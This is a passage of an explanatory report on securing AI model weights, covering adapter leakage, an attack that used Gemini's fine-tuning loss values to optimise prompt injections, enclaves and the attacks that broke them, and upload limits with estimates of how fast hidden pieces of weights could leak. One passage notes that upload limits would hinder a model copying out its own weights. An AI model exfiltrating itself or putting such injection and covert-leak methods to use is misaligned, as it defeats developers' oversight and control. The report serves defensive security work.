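LoRA training usually starts with $B$ set to zero, so the adapter has no effect at first. The gradient for $A$ is then also zero, and the first training step changes only $B$. A customer who downloads the adapter after that step sees a change in $B$ computed from $GA^{\top}$, whose columns are 16 weighted sums of the 8,192 columns of $G$. The server computes $G$ from the internal vectors that enter this layer and the error signals that come back through all the later layers. Customers of a chat interface never see anything derived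 so directly from a model's internals.

The trace is faint. Tinker's tutorials use Adam, a common method for updating weights, which rescales each step according to the recent size of the gradient. After one step, the change in $B$ shows little more than the sign of each entry of $GA^{\top}$. After many steps, the adapter mixes the traces of many gradients, which the customer would have to separate.

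The adapter in the earlier example contains 1/256 as many numbers as $W$. At equal precision, a customer would need at least 256 adapters to determine $W$, and probably many more, since their contents would overlap. That alone isn't much of a barrier, because a customer can train hundreds of adapters. Solving for $W$ would be harder, because it affects the gradients only through long nonlinear calculations.

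A provider must be far more careful with merged models. Merging adds $BA$ to $W$ and saves the result as one ordinary model, which anyone can run without the original. This is convenient for open models, and Thinking Machines supplies a merging tool that takes the base weights from a public site. A developer that handed out merged versions of a secret model would give away complete working copies.

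An attacker could also use those copies to recover the original weights. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) describes an attacker who has several models fine-tuned with LoRA from the same unknown base model. Each has weights $W + B_iA_i$, where $W$ is shared and $B_iA_i$ is low-rank, so the attacker looks for a single matrix that differs from each model's weights by a low-rank matrix. The attack needs the merged weights and doesn't work on adapters alone.

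Tinker's record can't show how secure a secret model would remain if customers could download adapters for it, because Tinker's customers can already download the base models elsewhere and have no reason to try reconstructing them. The developer of a secret model can avoid this possible risk by keeping adapters on its own servers. Customers would lose little, since they can't use an adapter without the base model.

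### Copying somebody else's adapter

Researchers have measured a related leak where the base model is public but the adapter is secret. For instance, a software company with a valuable adapter and a hospital with patient records might want to train the adapter further on those records without showing each other what they have. Cryptographers have designed protocols that let them do this.

*VeilTune* (2026) attacked three of these protocols (SAP, PrivTuner and SecP-Tuning). All three hide the software company's model from the hospital but let the hospital see some intermediate results. SAP reveals internal vectors of the model, and the other two reveal the logits for the hospital's own inputs.

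The attack resembles distillation. The hospital creates a blank adapter $\hat\theta$ with the same structure, attaches it to the public model, and trains it until its results match the ones the protocol revealed:

$$\min_{\hat\theta}\ \sum_t \lVert g(X_t;\hat\theta)-o_t\rVert^2$$

Here $X_t$ is a batch of the hospital's inputs, $o_t$ is what the protocol revealed about that batch, and $g$ is what the copy produces. A more active attacker also slips public sentences into the batches to get more answers. These sentences don't enter the training loss, so the attacker still follows the protocol.

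*VeilTune* found that the results revealed under each of the three protocols were enough to copy the adapter. Two of the protocols revealed only logits, which a chat interface might also return. The finding doesn't apply to a secret base model, because the attacker already had nearly all of the weights. But it matters to a company whose valuable work is an adapter on an open model, since encrypting the training does not protect the adapter if the outputs reveal it.

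### The loss values that Google returned

In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) used the loss values from Google's Gemini fine-tuning API to improve prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in text the model will read for someone else, such as an email or a code comment, hoping the model will obey it.

Attackers can improve such an instruction automatically if they can measure how close the model is to giving the answer they want. They make small changes to the wording and keep the ones that help. Logprobs can be used to measure this, but providers had mostly stopped returning enough of them.

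Google's fine-tuning interface provided a substitute by reporting the training loss at each step. The loss measures how low a probability the model assigns to the desired answer. For a single-token answer, it is that token's logprob with the sign reversed. The researchers kept the training so weak that the model hardly changed, so the reported loss described the original model. They ignored the resulting tuned model.

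Google had not published how it calculated the loss, and it shuffled the examples before training, so the reported values came back in a different order. The researchers had to show that the values were informative despite some noise, and to work out which value belonged to which example.

They tested the method on PurpleLlama, a public collection of prompt injections.

| Model | Original injections | Random changes, no loss values | Changes guided by the loss |
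|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28% | 44% | 65% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 43% | 61% | 82% |

The middle column matters because random changes to the wording helped too. Slightly more than half of the total improvement came from the loss values. The method succeeded only about 10% to 20% of the time for injections that tried to send users to a fake password-reset page. All the attacks together cost less than $10 because Google didn't charge for the fine-tuning jobs, but each attack took 15 hours against the older model and 60 against the newer one.

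Labunets and colleagues reported their findings to Google in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google raised the lowest permitted learning rate so that training could no longer leave the model almost unchanged. It also required at least four examples per batch, which prevented customers from linking a loss value to a single input.

The researchers doubted that such limits would work in general, because honest developers also benefit from precise control over training. For example, small learning rates can make training more stable. When the researchers compared other providers in April 2025, OpenAI still allowed batches of one example. It had raised its minimum learning rate around January, before they had reported anything to it, and they did not know why.

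Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* explains that the company retired Gemini 1.5 Flash-001, the last model that could be fine-tuned through the affected interface, in May 2025, a month after Google's changes. Google planned to bring fine-tuning back to the interface and still offered it on its cloud platform. It did not connect the retirement with the attack.

The attack wasn't designed to recover weights, and it recovered none. It obtained roughly what a chat interface with detailed logprobs would have revealed, so a provider that removes logprobs from one interface has to check whether another still returns equivalent information. The loss values could also guide other attacks, since the method works for any prompt and any desired answer.

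Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards while the weights stay on the provider's machines. Earlier experiments cited by Labunets and colleagues showed this for OpenAI's GPT models.

### OpenAI winds down its service

On May 7, 2026, OpenAI told developers that it was ending self-serve fine-tuning. From that day, organisations that had never used the service could not start using it. On July 2, OpenAI also cut off those that had not called a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new fine-tuning jobs until January 6, 2027.

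Customers can use a tuned model until OpenAI retires its base model, which for many of them will be very soon. The newest models that OpenAI lets customers tune are the GPT-4.1 family and the reasoning model o4-mini, both from April 2025. OpenAI will shut down the main GPT-4.1 model and its tuned versions on January 14, 2027. A customer who tuned the model on the last permitted day would have about a week to use the result, unless OpenAI agreed to provide dedicated capacity for longer.

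OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) on the blog of the software company Tessl. OpenAI argued that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than older ones, and that writing a good prompt had become cheaper and faster than training, so it saw fewer uses that required fine-tuning. In *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one customer guessed that the company wanted to save money. Neither the official timeline nor the quoted email mentions security.

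The stated reason is plausible, because many customers fine-tuned models only to get answers in a consistent format. But Laurie Voss, who works for the software company Arize, told his followers that a few firms, such as the coding companies Cursor and Cognition, were training models more than ever. By Voss's account, these firms have their own machine-learning teams and chips, so they would gain little from a service that only accepts a file of examples.

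### What other providers still offer

Other companies continue to sell fine-tuning of closed models, but mostly of small or old ones.

| Provider | Closed models that customers can tune | Documentation from |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | August 2026 |
| Amazon | Its own Nova models; Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku | June to August 2026 |
| Microsoft | OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, for current customers; o4-mini | February to April 2026 |

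Google's offer is the most up to date of the three. Customers can tune Gemini 3.5 Flash on example answers or through reinforcement learning with a reward function they write. The tuned model runs on Google's servers, and its answers cost 1.5 times as much as the untuned model's.

AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists no Claude models, only Amazon's closed Nova 2 Lite and two open models.

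Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud and has continued to offer some fine-tuning. In February 2026 it extended training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for existing customers, according to its blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026). In April it made reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini available from more than 13 of its cloud regions (Microsoft, 2026).

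All three companies use the older design, in which the provider runs the algorithm. The newer design has spread among companies that host open models. Fireworks AI, for example, offers the same division of work as Tinker, in which the customer's loss function runs on the customer's own computer.

Thinking Machines released its own model, Inkling, in July 2026 and offers it on Tinker. It published the full weights, so Tinker still has no secret base model that downloads could expose. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* cautions that the company may not publish the weights of later models. If it keeps a later model's weights secret and offers that model on Tinker, it will have to decide whether customers can still download their adapters and see the logprobs of any token they choose.

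## Can hardware hide the weights from whoever runs the machine?

A developer that rents servers from a cloud provider, or installs a model in a customer's building, puts its weights on machines someone else controls. Encryption protects the weights in transit and in storage, but the processor needs them unencrypted to run the model.

Cryptographers have looked for ways to do a model's multiplications without decrypting anything. Chip makers have built processors that decrypt the weights in a part of memory the operator can't read. Only the chip makers' approach is fast enough for large models, but it offers much less protection against someone who can open the machine.

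### Computing on encrypted weights

Some ciphers let a computer calculate with numbers it can't read. A toy version of the RSA cipher encrypts a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 31. A computer given only 8 and 31 can multiply them to get 248, which leaves a remainder of 17 after division by 33. The cipher also encrypts 8, the product of 2 and 4, as 17.

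RSA allows only multiplication of encrypted numbers. Fully homomorphic encryption also allows addition, so in principle a neural network could run on encrypted weights. But each encrypted number takes up far more space than the original, and each operation requires far more computation. The model's output is also encrypted, so a customer who ran the model this way would need the developer's help to decrypt every token.

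Multi-party computation splits the weights between operators who don't trust each other. Suppose a neuron has the weights $(2,-1)$. Operator A gets $(5,3)$ and operator B gets $(-3,-4)$, which add up to the real weights. For the input $(3,4)$, A calculates 27 and B calculates −25, and the sum is 2, the same result the real weights give. In a real scheme the shares are random numbers from a very large range, so neither share reveals anything by itself.

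If the neuron then applies ReLU, the operators can't each apply it to their own share. The correct result is still 2, but A would get 27 and B would get 0, which add up to 27. The operators therefore have to exchange messages at every step that isn't a simple sum. If a model had 100 layers, each layer needed ten exchanges and each exchange took a millisecond, they would spend one second waiting for every token. The operators could also pool their shares and recover the weights, so a customer must not control both.

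*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, concluded that homomorphic encryption was not yet mature enough for the scale and speed that AI models require.

### An enclave and its measurement

Confidential computing lets the processor use the real weights and tries to hide them from everyone else. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three parties: the model's owner, the customer who supplies the data, and the service provider who runs the machine. The owner wants to hide the weights from the other two, and the customer wants to hide the conversation from the other two. All three must still trust the company that made the chip.

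The program that runs the model sits in a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The processor keeps all other software out of the enclave's memory, even the operating system, which can normally read everything. It also encrypts what the enclave writes to the memory chips and switches off debugging tools that could show what the program is doing. Intel's versions are called SGX and TDX, AMD's is SEV-SNP, and Amazon's is Nitro.

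An enclave is of little use if the operator can put a dishonest program in it. The machine therefore measures each piece of software before running it. It uses a hash function $H$, which turns a file of any size into a short number that changes completely if the file changes at all. Starting from a fixed value $m_0$, the machine folds in each component $c_k$ as it loads:

$$m_k = H\big(m_{k-1}\,\Vert\,H(c_k)\big)$$

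The symbol $\Vert$ means joining the two numbers end to end. If $c_1$ is the start-up code, $c_2$ the operating system and $c_3$ the serving program, then $m_3$ depends on all three and on their order. If an operator adds one line to the serving program that copies the weights somewhere else, $m_3$ changes, and the operator has no practical way to change it back.

The hardware then signs the measurement with a private key that should never leave the hardware. This signed report is called an attestation. The developer checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the program it approved.

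Attestation proves which program is running, but the program may still have flaws. A server running the version of Triton that Wiz took over in 2025 would have passed attestation if the developer had approved that version. An attacker could then have sent it a malicious request and read the weights from inside the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want to keep outside code to a minimum, as RAND does. This is hard because serving programs normally use large machine-learning libraries.

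They also want all the parties to be able to read the source code. Whoever compiles the code could secretly change it, though, so the running program might not match the source. To check this, they prefer a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the program separately and confirms that the results are identical. The program can be public because it is a general loader that contains no secrets and receives the weights and architecture only after attestation.

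### Handing over the key

The developer encrypts the weights with a key $K$ before they leave its machines, and a key management system protects $K$. When the enclave starts, it creates a new public key $P$ and a matching private key, and includes $P$ in its attestation. The key management system checks the attestation, encrypts $K$ with $P$ and sends back the result. Only the enclave has the private key, so only it can recover $K$ and decrypt the weights.

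The operator carries all these messages between the enclave and the outside world but cannot read $K$. It also cannot replace $P$ with its own key, because the hardware's signature covers $P$ and would no longer match.

Much depends on where the key management system runs.

| Location | Who could misuse it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | The provider, or anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account | Little; the service may already support enclaves |
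| A machine the developer owns | Anyone who breaks into that machine | Building it securely and connecting to it over an outside network |
| Inside the enclave | Anyone who breaks the enclave | Keeping the key when the enclave has no permanent storage |

The cloud provider's service is the most convenient and the easiest to undermine. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an attacker takes over the developer's administrator account at Amazon, finds the encrypted weights in storage, changes the rule for who may use the key, and decrypts the file without touching the enclave. RAND's two highest security levels in effect require the key to stay inside the enclave. With some current products, that means leaving an enclave running at all times so that the key stays in its memory.

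When the developer releases a new version of its enclave program to fix a flaw, it must also stop giving the key to the old version. Otherwise an attacker can start the old version, pass attestation and exploit the flaw. For especially dangerous models, the paper suggests keeping the key management system offline except when a server needs to load the weights. An attacker would then have only short periods in which to request the key.

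These precautions cover only the running model. If the developer trained it on ordinary machines, a readable copy of the weights existed there before anyone encrypted them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose destroying that copy as soon as the encrypted version is ready, or doing the final training inside an enclave as well. In that case even the developer's staff would have no direct access to the weights.

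### From the processor to the accelerator

The weights must then move from the ordinary processor to the accelerators, which are separate chips. Newer accelerators have their own enclaves. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes how this works on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips. The processor's enclave encrypts the weights before sending them to the accelerator. The accelerator decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory, where hardware barriers block access by the operating system and the cloud provider's administrators.

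An accelerator without these features can still extend the processor's enclave if the hardware prevents all other software from using it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is "not airtight", because the weights travel unencrypted between the processor and the accelerator.

A leading model also needs many accelerators at once. Nvidia's standard H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model would need at least 13. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the accelerator as a single device and leave the high-speed links between accelerators out of their analysis. A developer that follows their design for a frontier model still has to protect those links, which carry the model's intermediate results.

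Encrypting the connection between processor and accelerator slows the machine down mostly at startup, when the server loads the terabyte of weights. The weights cross the connection only once, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens is about four kilobytes of text, 250 million times less data. The slowdown is greater for a server that keeps moving intermediate results in and out of the accelerator, for example to save them for prompt caching, and a developer would have to measure it on its own traffic.

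### What developers can already use

Most of the parts are on the market, but a developer has to assemble them. Nvidia shipped the H100 with confidential computing in 2023, according to a timeline on Ryan Hurst's security website, Unmitigated Risk.

| Offering | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, Google's Confidential Space, Microsoft's Azure Confidential VMs | Enclaves on rented processors | In service by June 2025 |
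| Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips | Enclaves on accelerators | Hopper's H100 shipped in 2023 |
| Google's confidential cluster nodes with H100s | Protected groups of machines for training and running models | Announced in May 2025 |
| Red Hat's work with the Tinfoil project | Encrypted model packages that open only inside an enclave | In development in October 2025, not a supported product |

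The Red Hat project most directly addresses the problem of hiding weights from a host. It would package a model in the format companies already use to distribute cloud software, so that a customer could install it with familiar tools. The developer would check the enclave before releasing the key, and the customer would check it before sending private data. Red Hat does not promise to turn this work into a product.

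Amazon goes further than most cloud providers in promising to keep its own staff out of customers' machines. It designed its Nitro system so that no operator can log in to one, put that promise into its terms of service and had the security company NCC Group review the design. Customers can't easily verify this themselves. A provider's staff may still be able to shut down, copy or reconfigure a machine through its administration tools, even if they can't see inside it.

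### Running the model on somebody else's premises

A bank or a government department may refuse to send its data to a developer's servers and ask to run the model in its own building. The developer can ship the encrypted weights and release the key only to an enclave it has checked. The enclave needs the key again each time it restarts, so the developer can cut off access by refusing the next request, but it can't take back the key from an enclave that is already running.

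The developer gives up much of its control over how the customer uses the model. The customer can disable any filter that runs outside the enclave, so the filters and query limits have to run inside it. Without query limits, a customer could distill the model as fast as the hardware allows. The customer also controls the network connection and could block the logs from leaving. The developer could program the enclave to stop answering when that happens, but then every network fault would interrupt the customer's service.

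Weights are easier to protect in a partner's cloud. An enclave would add to the controls and audits that Anthropic already requires of its partners, because a dishonest administrator could no longer copy the weights from memory just by logging in. The partner also has a reputation to protect, and its guards and cameras would make it hard for staff to tamper with a server unnoticed.

A customer that keeps the machine on its own premises can spend as long as it likes trying to extract the weights. The developer therefore needs the hardware to withstand physical tampering, but manufacturers do not promise that it will.

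### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

Over a few weeks in autumn 2025, researchers published Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, three physical attacks on enclaves. All three involve adding a device to the server. An attack from May 2026 needs only software.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Protection that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM and WireTap | A server with the older DDR4 memory | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
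| TEE.fail | A server with the current DDR5 memory, and control of its operating system | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and checks that rely on Nvidia's attestation |
| Attack on AMD's EPYC Milan | Software only | The root secret behind the chip's attestation |

Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves, a Foundation For Network Security* summarises the two DDR4 attacks, and The Hacker News (2025) reported that TEE.fail was the first to work on DDR5. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built the equipment for *TEE.fail* from second-hand parts for under $1,000, using tools a hobbyist might own. An earlier estimate for this kind of equipment was around $170,000.

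Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker must also have compromised the operating system. This rules out someone with only physical access, such as a cleaner, but not the company that runs the machine, which already controls the operating system.

In TEE.fail's most damaging result, Chuang and colleagues stole attestation keys from Intel machines that were fully up to date and that Intel's own checks rated as trustworthy. An attacker with such a key can sign a report that any program is running in a genuine enclave, even on a computer that has no enclave. A developer's key management system would receive a valid signature and the approved measurement, and would release the decryption key for the weights.

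The researchers also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. This let them run AI workloads without protection while passing the check meant to guarantee that protection. Their demonstrations targeted blockchain services and small AI applications, and nobody has reported the theft of a frontier model this way. But weights are a realistic target, since the Unmitigated Risk timeline lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory.

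The weakness arises because server chips encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always looks the same in encrypted form. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel's older enclaves for personal computers resisted this class of attack because they varied the encryption with every write. Intel stopped varying the encryption when it raised the amount of memory an enclave could protect from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, which made enclaves big enough for a large model.

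Intel has indicated that a software update can't change the memory encryption of existing chips, so restoring the older protection requires new hardware. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue mitigations. Both companies consider physical attacks out of scope and expect customers to use a cloud they trust.

The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a bank protecting its data from other tenants of a well-guarded data centre, but it does not help a developer whose weights sit in a building the potential thief owns. It also falls short of RAND's standard for SL4 and SL5, which includes enclaves with protection against physical attacks.

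Developers can partly compensate by restricting which machines receive the key. Chuang and colleagues report that users of enclaves have begun checking that a machine is in a secure cloud facility and keeping a list of individual chips known to be in safe places. If an attacker bought a server and stole its attestation key at home, a list would stop them from using that key to request somebody's weights. But a developer that installs a model at a customer's site has to put the customer's chips on the list.

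Preventing physical access isn't always enough either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. A developer can leave these older chips off its list of accepted chips, but the result still weakens the argument that enclaves are safe as long as nobody can touch the machine, especially since a cloud provider's own administrators may have the access such attacks require.

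### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

Even an undamaged enclave relies on cryptography to sign its attestation and receive its key. On December 2, 2026, the NSA urged operators of U.S. national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the agency called recent discoveries by AI companies and advances in quantum computing a "significant threat". But in a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

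Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the American post-quantum standards. The companies did not name the affected methods and are not publishing how the attacks work.

Outsiders have had to guess from the official wording. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Valsorda (2026) noticed that the NSA told operators to look for several methods based on 256-bit elliptic curves, which are common in digital signatures and key exchange. The agency still accepted the larger curve P-384 and the older RSA method as stopgaps. Valsorda inferred that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought.

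Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, drew conclusions from the same list with less confidence, because the NSA had preferred P-384 and long RSA keys for years and would have listed them even without a new attack. Both wrote on the day of the advisory. The next day, Google and Mozilla announced they were moving away from the 256-bit curve P-256. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that Chrome will stop trusting P-256 for certain important certificates while still accepting 2,048-bit RSA. That makes Valsorda's reading more likely, though it remains an inference.

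Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* gives the most specific account of the danger. Nobody has told Mozilla what the discoveries are, but it understands that there has been a major advance against at least one widely used public-key system, and it assumes that well-funded states might now be able to break one. It calls this an "immediate but narrow threat" to high-value targets, and the weights of a frontier model are such a target.

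None of this suggests that a thief can decrypt a stolen weight file directly. The methods on the NSA's list are all public-key, while developers normally encrypt large files with a symmetric cipher such as AES, which uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. AI has made some progress against AES too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a new attack on a shortened version of the cipher, but the attack does not affect any system in use.

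The exchange that delivers the key is more exposed. If it uses one of the weakened methods, someone who recorded it could later work out $K$ and decrypt any copy of the weights they have stolen. Changing the key afterwards would not protect copies already stolen. Developers can fix this in software by switching to post-quantum key exchange, which browsers and many servers already support.

Attestation may be harder to repair. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* describes the attestation key that TEE.fail extracted from Intel machines as an ECDSA key, a type of elliptic-curve key. If attackers could calculate such a key from public information, they could forge attestations without buying equipment or going near a server. The December statements do not show that anyone can do this to the keys in use. Whether it becomes possible depends on which curve each manufacturer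 chose and how much computation the unpublished attacks require.

The manufacturers would have to change the signing method, and some hardware can't be changed. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports the agency's warning that the built-in keys that a machine's security depends on may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. Many computers use a security chip to prove their identity, and Garrett says that most of these chips more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA. Switching such a chip to RSA avoids the suspect curve but makes each signature much slower.

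On November 30, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind two of the replacement standards. According to the company's statement, quoted in Zvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the attack beats earlier methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses. OpenAI and Anthropic say the weaknesses behind the December warnings are unrelated to this attack, and the cryptographers who reviewed it still recommend moving to the replacement standards.

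OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and the critical ones earlier. The NSA advises planning to replace equipment that can't make the change, and isolating and monitoring it until then.

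## Can the outgoing connection be made too narrow for the weights to leave?

An intruder who gets past the enclave, or finds a server that never had one, can read the weights but still has to move a terabyte or more out of the building. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* that this size might make weights much easier to secure than other files. If the only cable leaving a data centre carries at most 100 gigabytes a day, even an intruder who controls every machine inside can't send out more than that. Security engineers call such a cap an egress limit.

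A limit on outgoing data that lets a model's answers through could still make stealing its weights take a long time, because the weights are so large. This wouldn't work for most secrets, since a company's emails or source code would fit under any limit that left room for normal business.

How long it would take to send out the weights under an upload limit depends on how much the model writes, since the limit can't be lower than the traffic customers need. Greenblatt estimated that a company's best model would probably send out, over its whole life, at most a few orders of magnitude more data than the size of its weights. A developer that expected heavier use would do better to spend more on training. A limit protects cheaper models less, because they send out more data relative to their size. Developers keep these models small because they will run them often.

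Even if a model sends out only a hundred times its own size during a year in service, that is equal to the whole model about every four days. Greenblatt's proposal therefore relies on shrinking the traffic. Greenblatt, who said he was not a security expert, put the chance that it could cheaply rule out theft over the network at about 25%, and the chance that it would at least be a useful line of defence at about 60%.

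### A narrow exit

Greenblatt's design has an inner data centre, which holds the secret model, and an outer one, which deals with customers. Both also hold a weaker model that the company could accept losing. The outer centre sends in the customer's prompt with an identification number. The inner one sends back the number and a compressed answer, and the outer one uses the weaker model to decompress the answer. The inner centre never has to send the prompt back, which saves a lot of outgoing bandwidth if, as Greenblatt expects, models read more text than they write.

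Other data can stay inside too. If the model drafts several answers and picks the best, only that one has to leave. Researchers who use the model heavily could work in an intermediate zone with its own limit on outgoing data.

Greenblatt also wanted to keep the model's reasoning inside, but providers now send customers encrypted blocks of reasoning, which makes that harder. Encrypted data doesn't compress, and it looks random, so an inspector without the key could hardly tell it from stolen weights. A provider that wanted a tight limit could store the reasoning inside and give the customer a short reference number instead.

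The building would have one entrance, thick walls and radio shielding, and guards would search everyone who left. Splitters on the optical cable would feed several independent devices that count the outgoing data. The cable should also be too slow to carry the weights quickly, in case all the counters fail. Engineers would have to limit how much extra data an intruder could send through the timing of messages.

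This kind of limit doesn't stop an intruder from using the model in place, unmonitored. It also doesn't help against distillation, because a distiller wants the model's answers rather than its weights.

### Anthropic's limits and the SL5 draft

The preliminary limits that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 as part of its ASL-3 protections also help detect thefts. Security systems can block a suspected theft when they detect unusual traffic.

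Anthropic's main claim was a prediction that the limits would "over time" become low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before someone noticed, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. The report gives no figure for the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. To set any limit, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems, and this had already improved its ability to detect intruders. The company also saw the controls as preparation in case it one day had to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

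In its February 2026 risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the limits would also make it harder for the model to copy out its own weights, and that employees watching for unusual traffic would be more likely to catch it trying.

Anthropic's version depends on a person or program noticing the theft in time. In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap on every "weight enclave", their term for an isolated group of machines with access to the weights, so that the cap holds even if nobody detects the attempt. They add that the model must be substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Otherwise, the developer needs other controls.

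The condition is easier to meet in their design than in a commercial service. Their secure network has no public connection and exists mainly to let a company's most capable models do research internally. The enclave can strip out reasoning and summarise results before sending anything to the rest of the network.

Anything too big for the limit has to leave on encrypted disks. This could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, because the sites normally exchange large updates constantly. The draft includes a speculative alternative in which sites swap disks once a day. It lists the actual bandwidth limits among its open questions.

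### Calculating the time a theft takes

An intruder may prefer to work slowly and hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary answers. Brown and colleagues modelled such a theft in January 2026. The thief controls the server as well as many customer accounts, and collects the pieces through those accounts. The time in days is

$$T=\frac{M}{c\,E\,N\,s}$$

where $M$ is the size of the model in bits and $c$ is the number of times smaller the thief can make it. $E$ is the number of bits the server sends to each account per day, $N$ is the number of accounts the thief uses, and $s$ is the fraction of those bits that can carry stolen data. Brown and colleagues print $c$ above the line, as a multiplier, because they define it as the fraction of the model that remains after compression. Their value of 1/32 is the same as $c=32$ here.

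They chose values to resemble an attack on GPT-4. The model has 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each, or 28.8 trillion bits. Out of 100 million daily users, the thief controls 200,000. Each account receives ten pages of text a day, which is 240,000 bits, and a tenth of that can carry stolen data. The thief collects

$$240{,}000\times 200{,}000\times 0.1=4.8\text{ billion bits}$$

a day, or 600 megabytes. At that rate the uncompressed model takes 6,000 days, more than 16 years, and the compressed one takes 188.

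If the defender discovers the theft with probability $p$ on any given day, a thief who needs $T$ days finishes undetected with probability $(1-p)^T$. Brown and colleagues set $p$ at 0.1%. Their values give the following times and chances of success.

| What each account receives per day | Uncompressed weights | Weights compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days, 0.2% | 188 days, 83% |
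| Text and one image | 118 days, 89% | 3.7 days, 99.6% |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of voice | 6 days, 99.4% | 4.5 hours, over 99.9% |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours, over 99.9% | 7 minutes, over 99.9% |

The times are more useful than the percentages, which depend heavily on a guessed value of $p$. If the defender had a 1% chance of discovering the theft each day, the 188-day theft would succeed only 15% of the time. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they keep $p$ the same however fast the thief works, although a server leaking an entire model in seven minutes would surely attract more attention than one leaking 600 megabytes a day.

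The provider can reduce $E$ by sending less data and $N$ by closing fraudulent accounts, while the thief tries to increase $c$.

### Compressing the answers

Answers compress well because much of what a model writes is predictable. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used arithmetic coding, which uses few bits for likely tokens and many for unlikely ones. If the sender and the receiver have the same small model, and that model gives the next token a probability $q$, encoding the token takes about $-\log_2 q$ bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10.

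With the open model Mistral 7B as the shared model, this method compressed answers from a large collection of real chatbot conversations to 0.18 of their original size. The researchers then trained ten LoRA adapters on different topics, such as programming or role-play. With the right adapter, the answers shrank to 0.09 of their original size. A program that chose the adapter from the customer's prompt alone picked the right topic only 55% of the time, but it still reached 0.10 because even a wrong adapter helped.

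These ratios compare the compressed size with the bits needed to name each token, about 15 for Mistral's vocabulary, not with the size of an ordinary text file. A ratio of 0.18 means about 2.7 bits per token, and 0.09 means about 1.4. Greenblatt had thought 0.1 bits per token plausible in an optimistic case. He would have trained the two models to predict each other, which Rinberg and colleagues didn't do, but even 1.4 bits is more than ten times his figure.

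Compression also takes computing time, since the small model has to process every answer on both sides. The sender's and receiver's copies of that model must calculate identical probabilities, or the receiver can't restore the text. Rinberg and colleagues note that in practice, slight rounding differences often keep the probabilities from matching.

A provider can send even less data by having the model shorten its answers. On 90 competition mathematics problems, asking the model to restate its solution as briefly as possible reduced the ratio from 0.073 to 0.039. Accuracy barely fell, but the researchers didn't measure whether the shorter solutions were as clear or as useful for learning.

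One extreme way to compress a model's answers works like Twenty Questions. A small model, Claude Haiku, attempts a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. The large model, Claude Opus, answers them, and Haiku revises its work. The inner data centre can run its own copy of Haiku to generate the same questions, so only the ten one-bit answers have to leave. A typical Opus answer to a competition problem takes about 18,000 bits.

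The researchers tested this on problems that Haiku had got wrong and a stronger Claude model had solved. They also had Haiku answer its own questions to find out how much Opus contributed.

| Problems | Number | Solved after Haiku answered | Solved after Opus answered |
|---|---|---|---|
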